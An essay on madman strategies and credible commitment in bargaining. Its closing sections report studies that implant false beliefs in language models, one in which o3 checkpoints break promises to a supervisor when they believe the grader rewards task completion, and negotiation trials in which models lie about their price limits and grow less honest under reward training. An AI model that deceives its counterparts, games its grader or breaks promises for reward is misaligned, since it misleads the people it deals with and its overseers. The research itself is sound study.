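When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, he wanted a settlement in Vietnam that would leave South Vietnam in place. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*, he described to his new administration a "madman strategy" of raising military pressure at unpredictable intervals until North Vietnam made concessions. Burr and Kimball (2015), who edited declassified documents on the episode, report that he wanted the other side to think that he and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, "might be crazy". The White House also ordered secret mine-laying exercises to signal a threat.

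That October, Nixon ordered the Pentagon to raise the readiness of American nuclear forces. As Burr and Kimball (2002) describe in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, bombers stayed on higher alert for nearly three weeks, and air defense forces, tactical aircraft and missile submarines in the Pacific prepared for combat. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, interpret the order as a test of the madman theory, meant to show Moscow and Hanoi that Nixon would do whatever it took to end the war.

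Such an alert is more than talk, since it takes effort and carries some risk of an accident. But it can persuade only people who notice it. The Los Angeles Times reports that Moscow showed no concern, for reasons that remain unclear. Soviet leaders may not have cared, may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon believed, or may not have noticed. If they didn't notice, Nixon was in the same position as Schelling's house buyer when the seller has never heard about the buyer's bet.

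Historians disagree about whether the alert had this purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not definitively explain it. The White House had not told even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff what the alert was for. When the historian Jeremi Suri asked Kissinger about it more than 35 years later, Kissinger began, "Something had to be done," as Suri recalls in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*. An American president probably tried the strategy, but the episode is a poor test of whether it works.

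### The argument, premise by premise

The case for claiming madness has three steps:

1. A mad or uncontrolled actor would carry out a threat that a sane one would drop.
2. The target cannot tell which of the two is threatening him.
3. So the target should yield.

Whether a mad leader would carry out his threat depends on what "mad" means. In *Is Trump practising the madman theory?*, Chakraborty interviewed the political scientist Roseanne McManus, who distinguishes two kinds of perceived madness. An unpredictable leader might do anything, while an extremist is insensitive to the consequences of war, including casualties. The extremist would carry out the threat because the costs that would stop a sane leader don't stop him. This is less certain for the unpredictable leader, who might carry out the threat, forget about it, or do something he never threatened.

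The second step is only partly true, because the way a speaker makes the claim is itself evidence. Someone who can choose the right moment to announce that she has lost control probably still has much of it. Suppose that 30 percent of the leaders who threaten a country really are out of control, and that such leaders would issue a composed, well-timed warning about their own instability one time in five, while sane leaders would do so three times in five. A listener who hears such a warning should lower his estimate of the probability that the speaker is out of control from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. This objection doesn't apply to the extremist, who can calmly say that he does not mind casualties.

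A target who cannot tell real madness from pretended madness still need not yield. He must judge how likely madness is, and a claim to be mad doesn't raise that probability, because every sane coercer would also like him to believe it. Another letter in Inference quotes an American text on deterrence, which recommends that the country's "national persona" include the possibility of becoming "irrational and vindictive" if an enemy attacks its vital interests. An enemy who reads that advice learns that the country would be projecting this persona as a matter of policy.

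Defenders reasonably reply that a threat may work even if the target barely believes it. An opinion piece in Fair Observer argues that a leader need not be mad as long as others can't be certain that he isn't. Ellsberg's concept of critical risk supports this when the possible harm is enormous. But the doubt has to come from something other than the leader's own claim to be mad.

### A reputation built by conduct

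Actions can make observers doubt a leader's sanity if sane leaders seldom take them. McManus thinks that the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un probably has the strongest reputation for madness among the leaders Chakraborty asked her about, because he combined extreme threats with acts such as having his uncle and brother killed. Suppose that one leader in ten is mad, and that two in five mad leaders would do something of this kind, compared with one in 50 sane leaders. An observer who sees such an act should raise the chance that the leader is mad from 10 percent to 69 percent. If all leaders announced that they were mad, the observer's estimate would stay at 10 percent.

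Nixon never built a reputation for madness. McManus says that he did not act madly consistently enough for others to believe it, and that the Soviets considered him their favorite American president to work with. Three weeks of secret bomber alerts could hardly change that impression.

A reputation for madness can also fade without any single event disproving it. McManus thinks this happened to Vladimir Putin, who tried to convince Western governments that he was insensitive to the costs of using nuclear weapons but never used them, even when his army got bogged down in Ukraine. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a leader is mad, that a mad leader would have a 30 percent chance of carrying out his threat in any one crisis, and that a sane one would never do so. After five crises in which nothing happens, the observer should put the chance that the leader is mad at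 only 14 percent. The leader can prevent this only by carrying out some threats, which he hoped the reputation would let him avoid. Repeated empty threats also damage the record of honesty that makes ordinary diplomatic messages believable.

### Whether giving in ends the danger

In the claim game so far, conceding has always been safe. That assumption is reasonable when a contract binds the speaker. Once the seller accepts $16,000, Schelling's buyer has kept to his bet and has no reason to fight anyone. But a speaker who can't control what she does may not stop when the listener gives her what she asked for.

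Let m be the probability that a bound speaker collides with the listener anyway after he concedes. If q is his belief that she is bound, conceding now gives him 1 − qm on average, because he loses his payoff of 1 whenever she is bound and does not stop. Resisting still gives him 5(1 − q). Conceding is at least as good when

q ≥ 4 / (5 − m).

At m = 0 this is the familiar 0.8. At m = 0.5 the listener has to be 89 percent sure that she is bound, and at m = 1 he has to be certain, since giving in to someone who will attack regardless gains him nothing. If a collision pays −20, the corresponding threshold is 4 / (25 − 21m):

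| Chance of a collision after conceding (m) | Belief needed if a collision pays 0 | Belief needed if it pays −20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 66% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The second column of thresholds supports the defenders. When the danger is great, a listener should often concede even to a speaker who keeps the peace afterwards only half the time. The threshold stops being low only when a collision looks almost inevitable.

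Whatever makes a speaker's threat more believable may also make her promise to stop less believable. Suppose a mildly erratic leader persuades the listener that she is bound with probability 0.82, and that she would still attack after a concession with probability 0.05. He concedes, because his belief that she is bound exceeds the 0.81 needed for conceding to be worthwhile. A wilder leader raises his belief to 0.90, but he thinks she would attack after a concession with probability 0.60. That raises the threshold to 0.91, so he resists even though her threat is more credible.

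The kind of madness also affects m. An extremist who cares about a single province may stop once he has it, so m is low. A leader who might do anything may not stop even after a concession. A coercer would therefore like the listener to believe a narrow claim, that she can no longer retreat but can still stop if the listener concedes.

### Leaders with a reputation for madness

McManus's *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2019) was the first large statistical test of the theory. She used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness and related these to militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. An error in the variable for each side's share of military power affected all her main results, and she published corrected ones in 2020.

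Part of the analysis tested whether a reputation for madness deters other countries from starting disputes. Countries instead started disputes more often with leaders who had such a reputation. The data covered 62,384 observations, each pairing a possible initiator with a possible target. The possible target's leader had a strong reputation for madness in about 0.5 percent of observations and a slight one in 12 percent. Leaders with a slight reputation were about 1.4 times as likely to become targets as leaders with none, and the regression coefficient for a strong reputation was about five times the coefficient for a slight one.

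The rest of the analysis covered 759 disputes that had already begun and examined whether the target fought back. Targets did so 42 percent of the time, but the corrected estimates imply a rate a little under 60 percent when a leader with a strong reputation for madness started the dispute. The theory predicts the opposite, but such leaders started only about 14 of the disputes, and the effect vanished when McManus averaged reputations over five or ten years. The deterrence result is much more robust, since it stayed significant in more than 20 alternative versions of the analysis, including one that used only news sources from outside the United States.

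She also estimated that leaders with a strong reputation for madness were less likely than others to fight back when someone started a dispute with them. Several alternative versions of the estimate did not confirm this, and many of these leaders ran countries much weaker than their opponents. Still, the finding does not support the first step of the argument, that leaders whom the press calls mad are the ones who will fight whatever the consequences.

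The theory fits weak countries best. When the leader who started a dispute had a slight reputation for madness and his country held less than about 40 percent of the pair's combined military power, the target was significantly less likely to fight back. More power made both slight and strong reputations less useful. McManus explains this as a problem of assurance: a powerful country can attack again after a concession, so a target gains less by conceding to a leader it cannot trust. In the claim game, power raises m. She calls the support for this explanation mixed, because in the deterrence results a reputation for madness did more harm to leaders of weaker countries.

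It is hard to say whether reputations cause these outcomes. Journalists may call a leader mad because his country is already heading for war. McManus used reputations from the previous year and controlled for recent disputes, which reduces the problem but can't remove it. Many of the observations that most influence her results involve Saddam Hussein around the 1991 Gulf War, when hostile coverage and actual hostility were closely linked.

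### Gains abroad and costs at home

Experiments avoid that problem because the researcher decides which respondents hear that a leader seems mad. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five survey experiments and found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries. He describes this as clearer support for the theory than most earlier research had found. He also found that perceived madness significantly harms the leader at home, which could undermine the strategy. His findings may conflict less with McManus's than they seem to, because a survey can isolate the effect of a threat in a single crisis, while her data include the years before any crisis, when a reputation for madness seemed to attract disputes. Survey respondents also lose nothing if they misjudge the leader.

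Schwartz treats the domestic costs as a drawback, but in the claim game they also make the claim more credible. Suppose that appearing mad costs every speaker D at home, whether or not she really is. If D is 2 and the listener's prior is below 0.8, a sane speaker makes the claim only some of the time, and the listener concedes to half the claims, as he did when lying cost 2. But unlike the lying cost, D also falls on the speaker who really is bound, so her average payoff is 0.5 instead of 2.5. If D is 4.5, no sane speaker makes the claim and the listener always concedes, but the bound speaker still gets only 0.5. Whatever the value of D, she never keeps more than 1 of the 5 that the concession is worth, because a low cost leaves her claim hard to believe and a high one uses up most of the gain.

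This assumes that she cares somewhat about her standing at home. A leader who didn't care at all would lose much less by using the strategy, and a listener might take that indifference as one more sign of extremism.

### Threats since 2025

President Donald Trump's second term has brought the theory back into discussion. Latham (2026) describes tariffs and military options that come and go, and writes that the White House seems to regard unpredictability as an asset. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* accepts that the tariffs may follow this strategic logic but expects the approach to fail. It also notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the tariffs a negotiating strategy. A foreign government that believed Bessent would have had good reason to think the president could lift the tariffs whenever he chose.

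McManus told Chakraborty that Trump had cultivated a madman image more than most other leaders, and that his conduct in the 2026 war with Iran could support an image of both kinds of madness. He kept changing the war's stated goals, which suggests unpredictability, and his threat to "end a whole civilisation" suggested an unusual indifference to consequences. He then announced a two-week ceasefire while Iran remained defiant. A defender could say that the threat helped to bring about the ceasefire. McManus thinks distrust of Trump's commitment to peace may partly explain why Iran dragged its feet in negotiations, which is another example of the assurance problem. The Bulwark's review considers the threat a failure and compares it to his first-term threat of "fire and fury" against North Korea, which brought no progress on that country's nuclear weapons.

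The review also gives the defenders a better example. In October 1998 the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević asked the American envoy Richard Holbrooke whether the United States was crazy enough to bomb his country over Kosovo. Holbrooke said it was "just crazy enough", and within a few months American aircraft were bombing Belgrade. The claim was true, but it did not prevent the conflict. It also had little to do with madness, since Holbrooke was describing what a government in full control of itself was prepared to do.

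*It's a Mad World* (Zeitzoff 2026) recounts how Canada walked away from trade talks with the United States in August 2026 over demands it considered egregious. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced retaliatory tariffs, calling the 50 percent American tariffs an attack. Trump had already belittled Canada and called for annexing it. A government that expects further demands whatever it concedes has less reason to settle, even when refusing is expensive. Zeitzoff, a political scientist, argues that Trump exposes how badly scholars measure the things that theories of international relations describe, but does not refute the theories. The measurement problem affects this theory too, because nobody outside the Canadian cabinet knows whether it thought Trump was irrational, greedy or bluffing.

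In *Trump's threats just got a brutal reality check*, Burris reports that the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in September 2026 that Trump's power had rested on fear and that the fear was fading. Drezner relied largely on polls and American politics, so his argument applies less to foreign governments. McManus expects the greater damage to come outside crises, when other states will see the United States as a less reliable partner and as less responsible and competent.

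## Believing one's own claim

A leader who pretends to be mad may give herself away through her voice or conduct. If she believed her own claim, she would have no pretense to hide.

A negotiator who says "I cannot back down" may not believe it, and it may not be true. A liar doesn't believe it. A negotiator who has misread her instructions believes she is bound but is wrong. Schelling's house buyer, once he has made his bet, believes he is bound and is right. A negotiator can also be bound without believing it, for example if her board has withdrawn her authority and nobody has told her.

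A speaker who wrongly believes she is bound is effectively bound only if she acts on that belief when the listener resists. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that her client will pay no more than $16,000 for a house, and the seller refuses that price. If she leaves without a deal, she has acted as a bound speaker would. If she calls the client to check and learns that he would pay $18,000, she was never bound, even though she believed her claim.

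In the claim game, a free speaker who knows the truth gets 5 if the listener concedes and 1 if he resists. If she believes her own false claim and acts on it, she gets 5 or 0. So if the listener treats every claim alike, self-deception never raises her payoff and lowers it when he resists. It can raise her payoff if he resists claims that seem insincere but sometimes concedes to those that seem sincere. If he concedes to a sincere claim with probability c, self-deception gives her 5c on average, which exceeds the 1 she would get from an insincere claim when c is above 20 percent. Self-deception is therefore worthwhile only if listeners can tell, at least roughly, whether a speaker means what she says.

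### Commitments that the listener sees dimly

Even a listener who is good at judging sincerity will make mistakes. Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and the other observes that move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in that observation eliminates the first mover's advantage.

A variant of the claim game shows why. Suppose a free speaker can bind herself beforehand by giving up 0.1 of her payoff, and the listener sees whether she has done so but is mistaken one time in 100. If he is certain that she will bind herself, he treats any sign to the contrary as a mistake and concedes anyway, so she does better to stay free and keep the 0.1. If he is certain that she won't, he dismisses any sign of a commitment and resists, so binding herself would lead to a collision. The only stable prediction is that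 she stays free and he resists. She gets 1, but would have got 4.9 if he could see her choice without error.

This argument leaves out equilibria in which the players randomize. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has such an equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation. In the example above, the speaker binds herself 99.7 percent of the time, and the listener concedes 97 percent of the time even when he sees signs that she is free. She again averages about 4.9.

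That is odd behavior to expect of him, and people might not arrive at it. Schlag (2001) studied the noisy game under many models of learning and evolution, and in almost all of them play could settle where the advantage disappears. However, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of such a game in the laboratory, with signals of different quality, and found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

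Bagwell's problem arises because the listener thinks he already knows what the speaker will choose. If chance decides whether the speaker is bound, the listener can't be sure in advance. Suppose he puts the probability that the speaker is bound at 30 percent. Seeing a sign of commitment that is right 99 times in 100 raises that probability to 98 percent, and he concedes.

This difference supports an argument that the economist Robert Frank made in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). An angry person may retaliate even when doing so hurts her more than it helps, and other people would avoid provoking her if they knew this in advance. Frank thought that they often do know, because feelings show in the face and voice, which are hard to control. She does not choose her temper for the occasion, so a listener cannot infer it from her interests and has reason to observe her. But if his prior that a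 speaker is bound is 30 percent, he must read speakers correctly just over 90 percent of the time before he should concede to one who seems bound.

### When anyone can be sincere

Frank's signs are informative only while they are hard to fake, and a person who has convinced herself doesn't need to fake them. If self-deception is easy, a listener who can detect sincerity perfectly may still learn little about who will hold out.

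Suppose that p is 0.3 and the listener always knows whether a speaker believes her claim. If no free speaker can deceive herself, only bound speakers sound sincere. He concedes to them, there are no collisions, and he averages 3.8. Now suppose that any free speaker can convince herself at no cost. When he resists, her belief may hold, in which case they collide, or it may give way, in which case she backs down. The table shows an equilibrium for several values of the chance that it holds:

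| Chance that a self-deceived speaker holds out | Free speakers who deceive themselves | Collisions | Listener's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% or more | 30% of meetings | 3.50 |
| 25% | 16% | 31% | 3.36 |
| 50% | 29% | 36% | 3.00 |
| 70% | 86% | 61% | 1.40 |
| 100% | All | None | 1.00 |

When a self-deceived speaker has a 50 percent chance of holding out, for example, bound speakers make up 30 percent of everyone and self-deceived speakers another 20 percent. Four in five sincere claims then come from someone who won't back down, which leaves the listener indifferent between conceding and holding out. He concedes to one sincere claim in nine, just enough to make deceiving oneself as good as admitting the truth. Collisions happen in 36 percent of meetings, more often than if the listener had no idea who was sincere. Speakers who were bound from the start average 0.56 instead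 of 5.

If a speaker's belief in her own commitment always holds, sincerity is again a reliable sign of commitment. Every speaker who was free to back down has bound herself by believing her claim, so the listener concedes to everyone. Collisions are most common when self-deception makes many speakers stubborn, but not reliably enough for the listener to give in.

### Overconfidence before persuasion

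The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in the 1970s that natural selection favors some self-deception because a person who doesn't know she is lying gives fewer signs of it. Von Hippel and Trivers developed the idea in 2011, arguing that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. The thesis requires that people come to believe flattering falsehoods when they have someone to persuade, and that those beliefs make them more persuasive.

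In Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Deception and self-deception* (2019), participants took an intelligence test. One group then learned that they could earn money by persuading other participants, who played employers, that they had done well. A control group was not told this. The researchers next measured what participants privately believed about their own scores, and the group that had been told was significantly more overconfident.

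Schwardmann and van der Weele tied a monetary prize to participants' answers to discourage boasting. Each participant named the probability P at which she would be indifferent between a lottery that gave her the prize with probability P and a bet that gave her the prize if her score was among the two best in a random group of her peers. In procedures of this type, someone who names too high a probability sometimes bets on her own score when the lottery would have given her a better chance of winning.

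The penalty for a moderate mistake is small, though. If the lottery's odds are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, a person whose true chance is 50 percent but who names 60 lowers her chance of winning by only half a percentage point. Naming 80 would lower it by 4.5 points. In the claim game, a speaker with a false belief loses everything she would otherwise have had whenever the listener resists. People may indulge a flattering belief that does them almost no harm but drop one that is about to ruin a deal.

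Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether confidence persuades by giving participants noisy feedback that raised some people's confidence and lowered others' for reasons unrelated to ability. The more confident participants were more persuasive in the face-to-face meetings that followed. This is good evidence that listeners respond to what a speaker believes, since the researchers had changed that belief through the feedback.

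Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found similar links and looked at how the beliefs form. Participants were more likely to overestimate their performance if they expected to have to persuade others. When they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in ways that made good news more likely. The resulting confidence made them more persuasive.

A boast about a test score differs from a claim of commitment, because the employers wanted to know how able the speaker was, not whether she would walk out. An experiment by Gary Charness and co-authors, described in Soldà's summary of this research, is closer to a negotiation. People were more likely to state high confidence when it would deter a competitor from entering a tournament. But they may have been bluffing, so this finding alone doesn't show that they had deceived themselves.

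### Can a speaker decide to mean it?

The participants in these experiments came to their beliefs gradually, without deciding to. A negotiator who understands the claim game might want to adopt such a belief deliberately on the morning of the talks, but whether she could is a philosophical puzzle.

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagined a billionaire who offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will reach her account in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. She is free to change her mind after midnight and keep the money.

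In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person is offered a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make her ill for a day. She would happily be ill for a day for that money, but at midnight she knows that by the afternoon she will either have it or not, and drinking can't change that. She will then have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, so she expects not to drink, and a person who expects not to drink doesn't intend to. The contract also rules out workarounds such as hiring a hypnotist or signing a pledge to give away her fortune if she fails to drink. Kavka concluded that reasons for acting constrain our intentions much as evidence constrains our beliefs, so we cannot form either simply because doing so would benefit us.

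A listener who can detect sincerity resembles the scanner in the toxin puzzle. A speaker who can still back down would gain by truly intending to hold out, but she knows that if the listener resists, she will do better by backing down. Her position is easier than the toxin drinker's in one way, because if her intention makes the listener yield, she never has to act on it. The intention is therefore less likely to harm her, but this gives her no reason to hold out if he resists.

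Some philosophers think a rational person could win the million. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, which offers its own explanation of why she can't, names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent dissenters. Roughly, Gauthier held that it can be rational to carry out a plan if adopting it and seeing it through leaves you better off than never having adopted it. The toxin drinker passes this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. A negotiator whose claim has failed does not pass, because she gets 0 by holding out and would have had 1 without the plan. Gauthier himself later drew this distinction between keeping an assurance and carrying out a threat that has failed. So even if he was right about the toxin, a free speaker in the claim game cannot bind herself just by resolving to be bound.

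Kavka allowed one exception, for people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person could easily form the intention. She would also be bound in the claim game, by her character rather than by any recent decision.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make yourself irrational. In his example, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man reasons that the robber may kill them all anyway, to avoid being identified. He takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, then tells the robber that he loves his children and that the robber should go ahead and kill them. The robber can see that threats no longer influence the man, so the robber's best course is to flee.

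The drug works where willpower fails because the man can't undo its effect when the moment comes. Kavka's contract forbids this kind of trick. Like any other commitment, the drug works only if the other party, here the robber, notices the change. While it lasts, the man may also harm his family himself.

A negotiator has no such drug, but she can influence what she will believe by choosing her evidence, as the participants in Soldà's experiment did. She can consult only the colleagues who think the offer is final and avoid asking the board whether it would go higher. She could then sincerely say "this is our limit." But because one telephone call could correct the belief, she is likely to give it up as soon as the listener resists. She would then lose the bargaining advantage, but she might also avoid losing the deal.

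### Implanting beliefs in language models

Researchers can change a language model much as Parfit's drug changed the homeowner. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a large body of existing text, and further training can change what it treats as true. The most common method is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers generate thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted, then train the model on them.

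In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked how deep such beliefs go. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in the model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They checked whether the model used the claim in related work, such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it defended the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled what true statements produce.

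Models that only had the false claim in their instructions used it in their work but often abandoned it under pressure. Most claims implanted through training, however, survived both a warning that the model had just been trained on something false and four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions. In a separate test on a reasoning model, thinking for longer made almost no difference. Blatant falsehoods held up less well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could find the error in a text that stated the law when researchers asked it to.

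Slocum and colleagues also trained statistical detectors to pick out implanted falsehoods from a model's internal activity. In a smaller model, the detectors caught most of the falsehoods, but they missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about recent events before that date. Like those claims, "My client won't pay more than $16,000" contradicts nothing a model has learned, so it may be easy to implant and hard to detect.

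Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe new false claims without training it on each one. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with a short statement of the claim before each document, so that the model would accept any new claim stated in the same position. They then counted how often it acted on a new claim without citing the statement as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 percent before training to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000. When a user pushed back, these beliefs were weaker than those from training on each claim separately.

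Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for never mentioning where the claim came from, which raised the score further, but they warn that this may have taught it to hide the source without believing the claim any more firmly. Listeners who judge sincerity by a speaker's manner have the same trouble once speakers have practiced. "I cannot back down" is a claim about the speaker's own situation. For claims about the model's own situation, the researchers measure only whether its behavior changed and don't call the result belief, because the model might simply be going along with what it was told.

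### From belief to action

The outcome of the claim game depends on whether the model holds out, and the evidence on whether models act on their beliefs is mixed. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), a set of notes from Apollo Research, describes a "saliency problem" in which a model can recall an implanted fact when asked, yet reason and act in later tasks as if it had never learned it. The researchers got better results by writing documents that resembled the task more closely.

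Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar gap without implanting anything. They had a model move through a grid of walls and doors that it could see in full. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it anyway. They also estimated how much the model lost by not taking the best action given its own apparent beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, this loss averaged 0.47 when they forced the model to act immediately and 0.27 after it reasoned.

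Beliefs and decisions are more consistent with each other in more capable models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers to one kind of question, then used it to predict the answers to the other kind. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Less capable models did much worse.

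*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) came closest to testing whether a belief can make a model keep its word. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training, before any safety training. Each version had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. Some copies had learned from synthetic documents that the automated grader scoring their work rewards finishing the task, and others had learned that it rewards honesty.

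A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time in the first case and 9 percent in the second. Its rate before reading any documents was also near 87 percent, so the belief that honesty pays accounted for nearly all of the gap. An earlier version's rates were 40 and 24 percent, both well below its starting rate, probably because documents of either kind drew its attention to honesty.

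These beliefs concerned what the grader would reward, and they worked by changing what the model expected to gain. An implanted belief that backing down carries a heavy penalty might therefore make a model hold out, as a real penalty does for the union's officials. But a supervisor who is promised something wants the promise kept, and the experiment did not include an opponent who gains when the model gives way. The model's size could also matter in either direction. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence that implanted beliefs go deeper in larger models. Sutradhar and Roger, who worked with fairly small models, expect more capable ones to be better at noticing that a claim conflicts with what they know.

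## Final offers and false limits in negotiations by language models

A language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to converse and act for someone, can claim that it can't back down by misstating the limit its user gave it, without any implanted belief. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) recounts how about seventy Anthropic employees let such agents buy and sell goods for them for a week in December 2025. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. A buyer's agent may know that its user hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. It needs the higher figure to decide when to walk away, but the user loses money if the seller learns it. The agent could therefore help its user by falsely saying "I can't go above $500."

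### A loaf of bread

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) is the most detailed study of such claims. Two copies of the same model bargained over a cheap product such as rice, soap or bananas. In each trial, a computer drew a private limit for each side, the price at which that side could always trade on the open market instead. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so both could gain from a deal. In each of up to six rounds, both sides simultaneously submitted an offer and a short message. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two offers.

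In one trial, the model Claude Opus 4.7 was selling a loaf of bread with a limit of $1.32, and the buyer's limit was $2.64. The seller opened at $3.20. When the buyer offered $1.50, the seller replied that this barely covered the flour and its time, although $1.50 was above its limit. In the fourth round the seller wrote, "I can't go below $2.30." In its private note for that round, it wrote that an offer of $2.30 would signal that they were close to a deal. They traded at $2.30, which gave the seller 74 percent of the available gain.

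The buyer had good reason to doubt the claim. He had been told that possible seller limits were spread evenly from $1.20 to $2.35, so only about 4 percent of sellers would have had a limit of $2.30 or more.

The seller's false claim of a price floor came too late to affect the price, though it looks successful. The trade took place at $2.30, the midpoint of the two offers. The seller had asked for $2.30, so the buyer must have offered the same amount. He did so in the same round, before he could read the seller's message. The high opening price and the earlier remark about flour may have influenced his offer.

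Stating a true floor had no obvious effect in another trial either. A GPT-5.2 seller of bananas correctly wrote that $1.20 was its "bare-minimum". The buyer had just offered $1.40 and could have held firm, knowing that the seller would still profit. Instead it raised its offer to $1.55, and they traded at that price.

### Agents that knew more and earned less

Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 320 trials with each of five models. In a quarter of the trials, both sides were given both limits, and in another quarter, each was given only its own. In the rest, one side was given both limits and the other only its own limit and the range its opponent's limit fell in. GPT-5.2 then acted as a judge, with access to the messages and the true limits.

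The judge rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant an outright lie about the speaker's limit, 1 meant misleading claims that stopped short of a lie, and 2 meant withholding unhelpful facts without misleading anyone. It rated credulity on a similar scale, where 2 meant that an agent assessed claims critically and 3 meant that it tended to trust them. The table covers the trials in which only one side knew both limits. The first figure in each cell is for trials in which that side was the seller, and the second is for trials in which it was the buyer.

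| Model | Honesty of the informed side | Credulity of the other side | Informed side's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09, 1.02 | 2.58, 2.59 | 29%, 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04, 1.01 | 2.28, 2.61 | 28%, 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20, 1.16 | 2.25, 2.35 | 33%, 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13, 1.26 | 2.31, 2.51 | 41%, 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25, 1.23 | 2.48, 2.69 | 42%, 35% |

Game theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain. Here that side misled a fairly trusting opponent and still got less than half with every model. At one point, Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the prices to credulous agents conceding too much, but their figures show that those agents got the larger share.

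Their better explanation is that the informed side drifted towards the other side's extreme opening offer. In the bread example, suppose both limits are average, $1.78 for the seller and $2.93 for the buyer. A buyer who knows only the seller's range might open at the bottom of it, $1.20. A seller who knows the buyer's limit has no reason to ask for more than $2.93. If the seller asks for that and they split the difference, they trade at about $2.06, and the buyer gets 75 percent of the gain. The buyer's ignorance helps him because it lets him open with an offer that no real seller would accept.

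One of the published transcripts follows this pattern. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer of bottled water knew the seller would accept $3.03 but opened at $3.50. The seller didn't know the buyer's limit of $4.88 and opened at $4.75. They settled at $4.10, almost halfway between the two openings, which gave the seller 58 percent of the gain. The judge gave this seller a credulity score of 3 because it did not challenge what the buyer wrote, so an agent can be trusting in its messages and still do well on price.

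The credulity scores also vary with the setting. Buyers scored between 2.25 and 2.58 when only they lacked information, and between 1.44 and 1.88 when both sides did. The buyer's instructions were nearly the same in both settings, but in the second they added that the seller didn't know the buyer's limit either. The scores may differ because the sellers wrote different things, or because the judge had to give four ratings in the second setting and only two in the first.

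The results don't establish that misleading claims lose money. No informed agent had instructions to be honest, so how an honest one would have done is unknown. Its share might have been even smaller. Comparing models doesn't help either. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so one copy's gain was the other's loss, and every model averaged about half of the available gain however honest it was.

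### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to do more of whatever earned a reward. The reward was the agent's own share of the gain, or nothing if the negotiators failed to agree, and it did not reward deception directly. Both training methods they used made the agents tougher and lowered their honesty scores.

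A buyer trained against an untrained seller pushed prices down by about 45 percent of the available gain, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35 points. The table shows what happened to trained sellers facing an untrained buyer who didn't know their limit:

| | First training method | Second training method |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in price, as a share of the gain | 35 points | 47 points |
| Change in the seller's honesty score | −0.44 | −0.72 |
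| Change in the share of trials ending in a deal | −13 points | −28 points |
| Change in the seller's average earnings | +31 points | +18 points |

The second seller got higher prices and scored lower on honesty than the first, but it earned less because more of its negotiations failed. Its average price was slightly above what the buyer could have paid on the open market, so the buyer lost money by trading. Before the training, the buyer had averaged 63 percent of the gain.

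When copies of one trained model negotiated with each other, they closed fewer deals than untrained copies in some conditions and wasted up to 14 percent of the available gain. Crawford's model predicts this sort of deadlock when bargainers each take a small risk for a larger share, but here training produced it, and the models did not have to reason about the risk.

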